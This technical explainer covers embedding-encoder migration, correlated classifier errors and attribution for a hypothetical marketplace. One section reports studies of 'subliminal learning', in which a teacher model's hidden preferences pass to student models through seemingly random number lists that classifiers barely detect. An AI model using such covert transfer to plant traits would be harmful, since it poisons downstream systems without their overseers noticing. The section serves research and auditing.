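If the same encoder, old or new, encodes both the query and the listings, the query scores 0.98 with the jumper and 0.20 with the teapot. If the marketplace encodes queries with the new encoder but keeps the old listing vectors, the query scores −0.20 with the jumper and 0.98 with the teapot.

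Training gives an encoder no reason to prefer one orientation. A contrastive loss depends only on dot products between vectors that are trained together, and any rotation R leaves these unchanged:

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

The orientation of an encoder's embedding space depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Encoders also differ by more than a rotation, because a better one places some items closer together and others farther apart.

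Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, measured how well face recognition works when a new model's embeddings are compared with an old model's. They trained the old model on half of the people in a dataset and the new one on all of them. When the old model encoded both the query photos and the stored photos, the search identified 59.3% of people. When the new model encoded the queries and the old one the stored photos, the search identified 0.0%. In a test on recognizing pedestrians, mixing two encoders cut a precision score from 42.9% to 26.7%, a partial failure that is harder to notice because the results still look plausible.

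### What has to change along with the encoder

The search index is only one of the things that depend on the encoder:

| Part of the system | What the marketplace has to do |
|---|---|
| Vector index | Re-encode the listings and rebuild the index, including any clusters and codebooks |
| Embeddings stored as ranker features | Recompute them for current listings and for past listings in the training logs, then retrain the ranker |
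| Heads, such as the prohibited-goods classifier | Retrain and retest each one |
| Thresholds on cosines or scores | Set them again using labeled examples |
| Cached query and shopper vectors | Recompute or delete them |
| Small query encoder that imitates the large one | Train it again to imitate the new one |

A head fails for the same reason as the search. If a knitwear classifier has weights (4, 0), the jumper scores 4 with the old encoder and 0 with the new one. Retraining a head's 769 weights takes little computing, but a company may have dozens of heads, each with its own test set and team.

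Thresholds are easy to forget because they may be set in code far from any model. Suppose the marketplace treats two listings as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.90. A new encoder that places all clothing closer together could score two different jumpers above 0.90, and the marketplace would start hiding legitimate listings.

A system can accidentally mix cached vectors from different encoder versions. If it represents a shopper by averaging the vectors of the last ten items she clicked, some may come from the old encoder and others from the new one during a switch. The average then has no clear meaning in either encoder's space.

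Replacing the encoder can also change how a system must prepare its input. According to Google's developer guide *Embeddings*, the older gemini-embedding-001 returns one vector for each text in a list, while the newer gemini-embedding-2 returns a single vector for the whole list unless the developer wraps each text separately. The older model takes the task, such as search or classification, as a separate setting, while the newer one takes it as part of the text. Both models output vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, so an index built for one would accept vectors from the other without an error.

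Replacing a model that only writes labels touches none of these parts, so the team can relabel and retrain whenever it likes.

### Two versions side by side

To avoid mixing vectors, engineers usually build a complete second system while the old one answers all the searches. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, describe this "blue–green" rebuild as standard practice. In the marketplace it would have six steps:

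1. The team stores each vector under the listing's ID and the encoder's version number, so a program can't fetch one without stating which version it wants.
2. It starts parallel writes, which means that every new or edited listing goes through both encoders and into both stores.
3. It runs the backfill, encoding all the other listings with the new encoder.
4. It builds the new index, retrains the ranker and heads on the new vectors, and resets the thresholds.
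5. It runs copies of live searches through the new system without showing the results, then sends it a small share of shoppers.
6. It switches the remaining traffic and keeps the old system up to date for a few weeks in case it has to switch back.

The parallel writes have to start before the backfill. Otherwise a seller could edit a listing just after the backfill had processed it, and the new store would keep a vector of the old text.

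The backfill would take the same 58 chip-days as the original encoding, and encoding a million daily updates a second time would add about 14 chip-hours a day. A second copy of the graph index would take another 41 GB of fast memory. These amounts are modest for a company of this size. The larger problem is that the marketplace can't delete the old vectors until every ranker, head and cache has moved to the new ones, so one neglected classifier can keep both systems running for months.

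*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes a variation in which each query searches both indexes and the system merges the results. This can double the serving cost. Merging also needs care, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 from one encoder may indicate a weaker match than 0.7 from the other.

### Training the new encoder to fit the old vectors

Backward-compatible training tries to make the backfill unnecessary. It trains the new encoder so that its query vectors work against the old stored vectors. Shen and colleagues count an encoder as compatible if it passes this test, where M is a measure of accuracy:

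M(new queries, old stored vectors) > M(old queries, old stored vectors)

With the obvious method, which penalizes the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of each training image, the search identified only 0.5% of people. Shen and colleagues suspect that the penalty is too restrictive.

Their own method uses a leftover part of the old model. A face model learns by sorting training photos by person, and its last layer, the classifier, has one weight vector for each person. These weight vectors mark where each person belongs in the old space. The new training loss has two parts:

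L = L(new classifier, new encoder) + λ · L(old classifier, new encoder)

The first part is the ordinary training loss. The second is the loss from passing the new encoder's output through the old classifier, which stays frozen. This second loss can be small only if the new encoder places each face in roughly the region the old classifier assigns to that person. The weight λ sets how much compatibility counts.

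The results below come from a benchmark of about 3,500 people. Matching means deciding whether two sets of photos show the same person, at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. Search means finding a person in the stored collection, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Query encoder | Encoder of the stored photos | Matching | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
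| New, compatible training | Old | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| New, compatible training | Same new encoder | 85.4% | 73.9% |
| New, ordinary training | Same new encoder | 87.0% | 76.9% |

With no stored embeddings recomputed, the compatible encoder achieved 26% of the upgrade's possible gain in matching and 45% in search. An improved version, which also estimated where people absent from the old model's training data would belong in the old embedding space, reached 65% in search.

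The compatible encoder was also still worse than the ordinary one after a full backfill, by 1.6 points at matching and 3.0 points at search. Shen and colleagues call this loss minimal, but it is about 17% of what the upgrade would otherwise have gained.

The method can fail when the new model differs too much from the old one. When the old model was trained with a softmax loss and the new one with a different loss, upgrading lowered search accuracy against the old vectors from 54.2% to 45.5%. Compatibility also weakens over generations. In a chain of three models, each trained to be compatible with the one before, the third searched the first model's vectors less accurately (36.1%) than the second did (39.0%), despite training on twice as much data.

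Researchers later questioned whether avoiding the backfill was worth the loss of quality. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) presents a method meant to improve results steadily while the backfill runs and reach the new model's full accuracy by the end. *FastFill* (2023) trains the new model without a compatibility constraint and uses uncertainty estimates to decide which vectors to replace first.

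Only a company that trains its own encoder can use compatible training, so a marketplace that downloads or rents its encoder has to work with the finished model.

### An adapter and the bar it has to clear

Vejendla's Drift-Adapter leaves both encoders alone and translates between them. The new model encodes the query, a small function g converts the result into the old space, and the old index searches as before. To train g, engineers encode a sample of n stored items with the new model and minimize the average squared error:

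L = (1/n) Σ |g(f_new(d)) − f_old(d)|²

The old vectors f_old(d) are already in the index. Encoding 20,000 items with the new encoder, the number used in Vejendla's experiments, would take one of the marketplace's chips about 17 minutes. In the two-number example, g would learn to rotate every vector back by 90 degrees, and the search would return the jumper again.

Vejendla tested three adapters: a pure rotation, a compact linear map with a shift, and a small neural network. In an upgrade from the MiniLM encoder to MPNet on three text collections of a million items, the adapters recovered 95% to 99% of the recall of full re-encoding and added less than 10 microseconds to each query. When the old model was GloVe, a much simpler method that averages word vectors, the best adapter recovered only 71.5%.

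These percentages measure how closely the adapter imitates the new model rather than overall search quality, because Vejendla counted an item as correct if it was among the new model's own nearest neighbors. Vejendla also doesn't report how the old encoder scored when it encoded the queries too, which is the marketplace's current setup.

The loss is a reason to want that comparison, because it trains the adapter to reproduce the old encoder's vectors. If the adapter did this perfectly for queries, the search would return exactly the old results, which the marketplace could get by keeping the old query encoder. An adapter might still do a little better by chance or by smoothing out the old encoder's errors, but the loss doesn't train it to.

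Zhao and colleagues therefore judged adapters by whether they beat the old model. They measured recall of relevant documents in the top ten results, on a million web passages with human relevance judgments and on a smaller collection of code. Upgrading from MiniLM to a model called bge-base raised recall from 0.8335 to 0.8805. An adapter on this pair has to reach this share of the new model's recall just to match the old one:

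0.8335 / 0.8805 = 94.7%

The best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%, and a pure rotation reached 47%. The bar and the best adapter on some of the other pairs were:

| Upgrade | Needed to match the old model | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 94.7% | 64% |
| bge-small to bge-base | 98.3% | 78% |
| MiniLM to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 91.9% | 74% |
| CodeSage small to CodeSage base | 99.9% | 99% |
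| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to 8B | about 95% | 96% |

The CodeSage adapter falls within Vejendla's range of 95% to 99% but still performs worse than keeping the old encoder. Only one of the 15 pairs, two Qwen models from the same family, had an adapter that beat the old encoder. That adapter raised recall by 0.004, about 11% of the gain from the full upgrade and less than the 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that matters.

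The two papers don't directly contradict each other. They used different collections and model pairs. Vejendla's queries were documents like those in the index, while most of Zhao and colleagues' queries were short questions. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat his experiments, and they say they object to the baseline. A team considering an adapter can settle the question for its own system by comparing the adapter with the old encoder on a few hundred judged queries.

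### Letting the old index choose the candidates

Window re-ranking uses the new model sooner. The old model encodes the query, and the old index returns a window of, say, 50 candidates. The system encodes any of the 50 that don't yet have new vectors, stores those vectors, and ranks all 50 with the new model. A background job encodes the rest of the catalog.

In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, window re-ranking came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall while the migration was still running. A rebuild served the old model's results during that time, and its recall was 0.0471 below the new model's. By the time the test queries had arrived, window re-ranking had encoded 26.4% of the passages and the rebuild's background job had encoded 3%.

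Neither approach reduces the total amount of encoding. To retire the old index, the marketplace needs a new vector for every listing it still holds, so reusing the old index only changes when it encodes them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the definition of a finished migration, and they contribute a way to estimate how much of the work comes early.

Suppose each of m queries picks a window of K documents at random from N. A given document escapes one window with probability 1 − K/N, and escapes all of them with that probability raised to the power m. The expected share of documents that the system has to encode is therefore:

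1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With N = 1,000,000, K = 50 and m = 6,980, this is:

1 − 0.99995^6,980 = 1 − 0.705 = 0.295

The measured shares were lower, between 0.254 and 0.265 depending on the old encoder, because some documents lie close to many queries, which makes real windows overlap more than random ones. Zhao and colleagues proved that such unevenness can only lower the expected share, so the formula is an upper bound for any traffic whose queries arrive independently. For example, with two documents and two queries, if each query touches each document with probability 0.5, the chance that both queries miss a given document is 25%. If each query instead touches one document with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the average chance that both miss a document rises to (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 41%.

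A team can get a closer estimate by running its logged queries through the old index and counting the distinct documents in the windows. This doesn't require encoding anything with the new model, and it took under three minutes per encoder for the million passages.

The formula gives a worse result for the marketplace. With 100 million listings, windows of 50 and about 833,000 searches in an average hour, the bound on listings touched after one hour is 34%, or 34 million. Encoding that many in an hour would take about 470 chips. Repeated queries would lower the real number, perhaps by a lot, but a busy site may still have to do most of the encoding almost at once. In Zhao and colleagues' code collection, which had nearly as many queries as documents, windows of 25 touched all but 12 of the 45,773 functions, so window re-ranking deferred almost no encoding.

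Early in the migration, most of the 50 candidates have no new vector, so the shopper also has to wait while they are encoded. The marketplace's limit is 100 milliseconds. Encoding 50 passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one Nvidia RTX 4090 D, and a query stuck behind a background batch could wait up to 665 milliseconds more.

Testing on a small collection can underestimate the loss in recall. In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, windows of 25 lost 0.009 of recall on a million passages but 0.022 on the full 8.8 million, where the team needed windows of 50. The estimate of how much of the collection would be touched did hold at full size, where windows of 50 touched 3.75%.

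The experiments replayed recorded queries and did not measure performance under live load. They also used fixed collections, whereas marketplace listings come and go. A listing that sells before the background job reaches it never needs to be re-encoded, so a slow migration could save some work.

Some encoder upgrades aren't worth the migration work. Replacing bge-base with e5-base changed recall from 0.8805 to 0.8796. Before starting a backfill, a team can check whether an upgrade improves recall by running a test with relevance judgments, preferably on a large part of its own catalog.

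### When the provider sets the date

A company that runs its own encoder can postpone an upgrade for as long as it likes, but one that rents an encoder through an API depends on the provider's schedule.

Google's *Gemini deprecations*, a table last updated in June 2026, lists text-embedding-004 as shut down on 14 January 2026, 21 months after its release. The earliest possible shutdown date for gemini-embedding-001 was 14 July 2026, a year after its release, though Google's developer guide still offers the model for text. Shutdown dates can also change. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* (2025) gave 14 August 2025 as the date for an older model, embedding-001, but the later table lists 30 October.

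The same model can last longer on another service. Google Cloud plans to keep text-embedding-004 until April 2027. Microsoft plans to retire the OpenAI embedding models it hosts that same month, but OpenAI has announced no shutdown date for them on its own service. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timeline.

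| Service | Embedding models | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | text-embedding-004 | 14 January 2026 |
| Google, Gemini API | gemini-embedding-001 | 14 July 2026 at the earliest |
| Google Cloud | text-embedding-004, text-embedding-005, text-multilingual-embedding-002 | 1 April 2027 |
| Microsoft | text-embedding-ada-002, text-embedding-3-small, text-embedding-3-large | 15 April 2027 |
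| OpenAI | The same three as Microsoft | None announced |

*Deprecation notice* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that OpenAI emailed customers in 2026 to say text-embedding-3-small was among the models it was retiring, and then corrected itself. In another thread on the forum, *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a customer wrote that the model was part of its product flows and that disruptions would be "meaningful".

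After a shutdown, the marketplace still has all 100 million stored vectors, and the ranker can still use them. But the marketplace can no longer encode new queries or listings in the same space, so search works only for cached queries and the catalog slowly goes out of date. In *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, a thread on Google's cloud forum, geco1235 asked whether newer models preserve the old vector space. The reply was that customers must re-embed their entire text database. The retirement date therefore becomes the deadline for the backfill, even if the new model is no better for the marketplace's searches.

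A second backfill can be needed soon after the first. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), developers asked why their calls had stopped working, and the reply in February recommended gemini-embedding-001. Google's June table puts that model's earliest shutdown date five months after the reply and lists gemini-embedding-2 as the recommended replacement.

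Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which relays Google's announcements, reports that Google now automatically sends requests for some retired language models to newer ones. Doing the same with an embedding model would mix vectors from two spaces in the index without raising an error, unless the new model shares the old one's space. Google redirected requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2 in November 2026, and said that customers didn't need to re-index because the two models share a space.

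If the old encoder is shut down before the backfill is finished, an adapter becomes much more attractive, because the better option of searching with the old encoder is gone. Engineers can train an adapter even after the shutdown, since they need only the stored old vectors and new encodings of the same listings. Ordinary window re-ranking would fail because it needs the old model to encode each query, but the adapter can choose the candidates instead and the new model can re-rank them. A marketplace that had trained its own small query encoder to imitate the provider's could also keep searching the old index, though new listings would still need vectors.

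Six months is enough time for the computing, since the backfill spread over 180 days comes to about 556,000 listings a day, roughly half of what the marketplace already encodes for daily updates. Retraining and testing every head that uses the vectors is likely to take longer. The marketplace also needs the original text and photos of past listings, because it can't recover them from the old vectors, and without them the ranker loses part of its training history. An encoder with downloadable weights removes the provider's deadline, but the marketplace has to run it.

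## Errors and traits passed from one large model to many small ones

When the marketplace changes its encoder, every head and ranker that uses the vectors has to change with it. The encoder's mistakes reach all of those models too. Suppose a new listing has to pass five classifiers, any of which can block it, and each one misses 10% of counterfeits. If their misses are independent, the chance that a counterfeit gets past all five is:

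0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If all five miss the same counterfeits, the chance is 1 in 10, and four of the classifiers add nothing.

Most real systems fall in between. If half of each classifier's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, and the other half are independent, about 5% of counterfeits get through. Adding a sixth classifier with the same blind spot would hardly reduce that share.

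Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with a ratio:

H = (share of cases that every model gets wrong) / (product of the models' error rates)

H is 1 if the errors are independent. In the example, H is about 5,000 with the half-shared blind spot and 10,000 if the models all miss the same cases.

Correlated errors matter when one classifier is meant to catch another's mistakes, or when one person has to deal with several classifiers, even though correlation doesn't change how many mistakes each one makes. Five marketplaces that rent the same encoder might all block the same honest seller. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions across firms even if it never breaks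 down.

### How one model's mistakes reach the others

If an encoder gives a genuine handbag and a good fake the same vector, every head that uses only that vector gives them the same score, however well its team trains it. A head that also uses other data, such as the seller's payment history, can still tell the two apart. A compromised encoder also affects every model that uses it.

Labels pass on errors too, though random ones do little harm. Suppose a teacher flips each yes-or-no label at random with probability ε. A listing whose true chance of being counterfeit is p then gets the label "counterfeit" with probability:

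ε + (1 − 2ε) p

With ε = 0.1, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a p of 0.2 becomes 0.26. A student model with enough examples still ranks the two listings in the right order, and both probabilities stay on the correct side of 50%.

Language models' labeling errors are less random than artificial noise. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared the two at a similar overall error rate and found that Llama-3-70B's accuracy varied more from class to class. Small models learn patterned errors from their training labels, such as over-flagging comments that contain "you", and every model trained on the same labels learns the same errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* found that small classifiers trained on model-written labels performed worse, gave unstable predictions and stopped improving early.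 These problems were greater for complex tasks and rare classes, and filtering the labels or combining several models only partly helped.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models trained on the same data fail the same people. They trained simple models, including boosted trees, to predict several outcomes from US Census survey data and German loan records. The models either all learned from the same rows or each learned from its own random sample. Models that shared rows generally failed the same person more often, but error rates were nearly identical in the two setups, so checking accuracy would not reveal the difference. On the Census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups would also have missed the shared failures.

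Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for shared foundation models. They compared three ways of using or avoiding CLIP, an image–text model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities: training heads on its frozen features, fine-tuning it for each task, and training models from scratch. The heads on frozen features, the arrangement that most hybrid stacks use, failed together more than the fine-tuned models. The same was true on text, though the text datasets had no people in common, so the team could compare only groups. But on the celebrity photos, the models trained from scratch failed together most. The team suspects that CLIP's broad pretraining kept the other models from learning quirks of the photo collection. Giving each team its own small model therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

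### A second opinion from another company

A marketplace might hope to get independent labels by adding a teacher from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
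|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The last column assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Some are closer to the truth than others, which would produce agreement even between unrelated models, so the gap overstates how much agreement comes from shared training. For a team that wants a second opinion, the agreement has the same effect whatever its cause.

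On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, as a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others on wrong answers about 5.5 points more often. So the best available teachers are likely to make the most similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

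A majority vote can't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best of those models was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Combining teachers can still help, as it did for the retail search student whose AUC rose by 0.89 points.

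Agreement among models can also reveal errors in an answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it studied got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. If several models give the same answer and it differs from a human label, the label is worth rechecking.

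Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 firms that each interview a quarter of applicants. If the firms chose whom to interview at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a related simulation, employers hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random mix but made more similar errors. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

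*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training pipelines often fail to produce diverse models without deliberate effort. In the marketplace, checking payment records would probably be more independent of a text classifier than having another language model read the same text.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

A wrong label is at least visible to someone who checks it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that a reader of the data can't see, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

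1. They told a teacher model in its instructions that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instructions, on the lists.
4. They asked the student for its favorite animal, and compared its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instructions.

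With Qwen2.5-7B, students named several of the animals much more often, and the effect was larger for politicians. The control student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher had been told to favor him. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control's (AUC 0.53).

The effect was uneven, however. Students of Qwen teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Transfer was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and it was weaker when the teacher generated chess moves instead of numbers.

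The training method also affects transfer. Many teams fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of directions in which it can change each block of weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when its prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 12.9% without that prompt.

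In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately at each rank and found no such peak. Transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights strengthened transfer instead of preventing it.

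Skills can transfer as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to general instructions, while a control student's score stayed at the base model's 26.6%.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, leaving some extra outputs untrained. They then trained a student with the same starting weights only to match those extra outputs on random noise, and the student still recognized digits far better than chance.

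Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this with the mathematics of training. In simplified form, let Δ_T be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J record how each extra output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same weights and the changes are small, one training step with learning rate η moves the student's weights by:

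Δ_S ≈ η J Jᵀ Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is then:

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η |Jᵀ Δ_T|²

If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step to match the teacher's outputs on any input moves the student toward the teacher or not at all. This is because the overlap between that step and the teacher's own update is proportional to a squared length, which can't be negative. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between its weights and the teacher's also includes the difference between their starting points, so the step no longer points specifically toward what the teacher learned. If the two models have different designs, their weights don't correspond at all.

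Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found the teacher's instructions mostly push its internal activations in one direction, and the student learns roughly the same push. The direction depends on the model. Pushing OLMo's activations in its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

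Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the need for a shared start with small models whose training histories they could compare. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The rises are for successful runs only, in percentage points:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise | Largest rise |
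|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different designs | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer can happen between models that don't share a starting point, but it is usually tiny. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a company would probably notice that damage.

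Differences between models gave less protection against passing on traits when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In that setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. Much of what had passed was an open signal, the teacher's raised probability for words like "bear".

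### What a tree or a small encoder can inherit

A marketplace's boosted trees learn to predict a large model's grades from columns such as price and category. If the large model favors owls and grades owl jumpers higher, the trees can learn to rank those jumpers higher, provided some column identifies them. This is an ordinary labeling bias that people can find by comparing grades. Grades on kettles are very unlikely to teach the trees anything about owls, because a tree's prediction comes from the training rows that end up in the same leaf, and trees have no pretrained network in which owls and kettles share weights.

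Many small labels can together carry a lot of information. The 2 million yes-or-no labels in the weapons example can hold up to 2 million bits, while the 10,000 lists in the number experiment, with up to ten three-digit numbers each, can hold at most about 1 million. The student's different starting point and narrow output, rather than the small size of each label, protect it.

A small encoder such as BERT, pretrained separately from its teacher, has a shared network that could in principle pick up more from the teacher than a decision tree can. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hidden transfer into such an encoder would usually be weak. The experiments used language models and a digit classifier as students, so extending the results to search rankers and moderation classifiers is an inference, and extending them to trees is even more of one.

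Written training examples need more care because any model can learn from their ordinary meaning, whatever its starting weights. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which preferences passed between model families through answers to everyday instructions, after filters had removed every mention of the preference's target. Later researchers found that people and language models could often still spot traces of the preference in the filtered text.

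The need for caution is clearest when a student starts as a copy of its teacher, as when a company uses the same downloaded model to write training data and as the base for its encoder. The teacher's traits can then also affect systems that use the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that an image generator drew cats more often when its text encoder was a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for cats. The effect was much the same when the teacher had an aversion to them.

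A ranker's narrow output limits the kind of harm it can do more than the amount. It can only output scores, whatever errors or traits it inherits from a large model, so it can't write to a customer or act on a preference outside its task. But it can still rank one seller's listings lower in millions of searches.

### One source to audit

Shared origins, which Matthew Barnett stresses in his argument with Drexler, can also make faults easier to find and fix. If five classifiers learn from one teacher, people can find a fault that affects all five by checking 1,000 of the teacher's labels. Checking five separate teachers as thoroughly would take 5,000 labels. Engineers can correct the policy or the shared teacher once, though they still have to relabel the data and retrain each classifier. If the fault is in the encoder, they have to recompute the stored embeddings.

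People have to do at least some of the checking because a teacher model can't reliably evaluate its own students. Kim and colleagues found that a language model overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A team that fine-tunes a copy of its teacher should test the student's behavior as well as read the training data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering the data by meaning may not control what a student inherits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a model's gradients on the data might one day help detect hidden signals.

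For researchers who use model-written labels to estimate a trend, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5% to 10% of the data, which is typically enough to correct the bias. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes two main families of correction methods, both of which, like Threadsafe, rely on a random sample of human labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that these methods reduced false findings to about the rate with human labels alone, but missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than pooling human and model labels did.

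A marketplace that only wants to monitor error rates needs far fewer labels, because the margin of error depends on sample size and hardly at all on catalog size. If people label 1,000 random listings a month and a classifier is wrong on 10% of them, the margin is about 1.9 points, so a rise to 15% the next month would be obvious. The marketplace can also use the 300 confirmed counterfeits that test one classifier to check whether two classifiers miss the same items. When each misses 30, they should share about three misses if their errors are independent. If they share 20, the second classifier adds much less protection than its accuracy suggests.

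## Measuring how much of the performance the large model supplies

Engineers can trace an encoder's mistakes through the heads and rankers that use its vectors. It is harder to work out how much of the ranker's success comes from the encoder, because "how much" can mean three things:

- How much worse would the system be without the large model?
- How well can a model predict clicks from the embedding alone?
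- When engineers improve the large model, how much of the improvement reaches the serving model?

Each question needs its own experiment, and the answers for a single ranker can differ by a factor of six.

### One embedding, three values

Suppose the marketplace trains its ranker on different sets of inputs and measures how well each version predicts clicks on later data:

| Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|
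| None (guessing) | 0.50 |
| Behavioral features, such as past clicks | 0.74 |
| Embeddings | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.77 |

Removing the embeddings from the full ranker lowers its score by 0.03, from 0.77 to 0.74. Adding them to a ranker with no other inputs raises its score by 0.18, from 0.50 to 0.68. The two figures differ because the click history of older listings already contains much of what the encoder can infer, and the measured gain from adding a second input reflects only the information missing from the first.

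The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which engineers could add the inputs. With two inputs there are two orders, so the embeddings contribute (0.18 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.105 and the behavioral features contribute (0.24 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.165. These add up to 0.27, the ranker's total gain over guessing. The two removal values add up to only 0.12, and the values for each input alone add up to 0.42.

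With n groups of inputs, the Shapley value of group i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other groups, and v(S) is the AUC of a ranker trained on S. With ten groups, the exact value requires an AUC for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, so teams usually estimate it from a sample of the orders in which groups can be added.

The result also depends on how engineers group the inputs. Suppose they split the behavioral features into clicks and purchases, each group gives an AUC of 0.74 by itself, and the embeddings still add 0.03 to either group or to both together. The embeddings now come first in only a third of the orders, so their Shapley value falls to 0.18 / 3 + 0.03 × 2 / 3 = 0.08, although the ranker is the same.

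For a team deciding whether to keep paying for the encoder, the relevant figure is the 0.03 it adds on top of click history, because the team will still have that history if it drops the encoder. For a new marketplace with no click history, the relevant figure is the 0.18 the encoder adds on its own. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or a budget, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular change.

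An input can also add more when combined with another change than it does alone. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* reports live tests of adding CLIP image embeddings to the system that picks an image for each title, and of merging five models, one per image format, into one. The embeddings alone changed Netflix's main discovery metric by −0.027% and the merger alone by +0.024%, neither statistically significant. Together they raised it by 0.127%, which was significant. Removing the embeddings from the final system would therefore lower the metric by about 0.10 percentage points, and their Shapley value is about 0.04 points. These estimates are noisy because they rely on two effects too small to distinguish from zero. But a team that had tested only the embeddings would probably have dropped them.

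### Retraining without the embedding, or shuffling it

The 0.74 in the example is the AUC of a ranker that engineers retrained without embeddings, so it had learned to make the most of the click history. Retraining this way measures the encoder's long-run value but understates the damage from an outage. If the embedding store failed suddenly, the existing ranker would not have been retrained, and its AUC might fall to 0.65.

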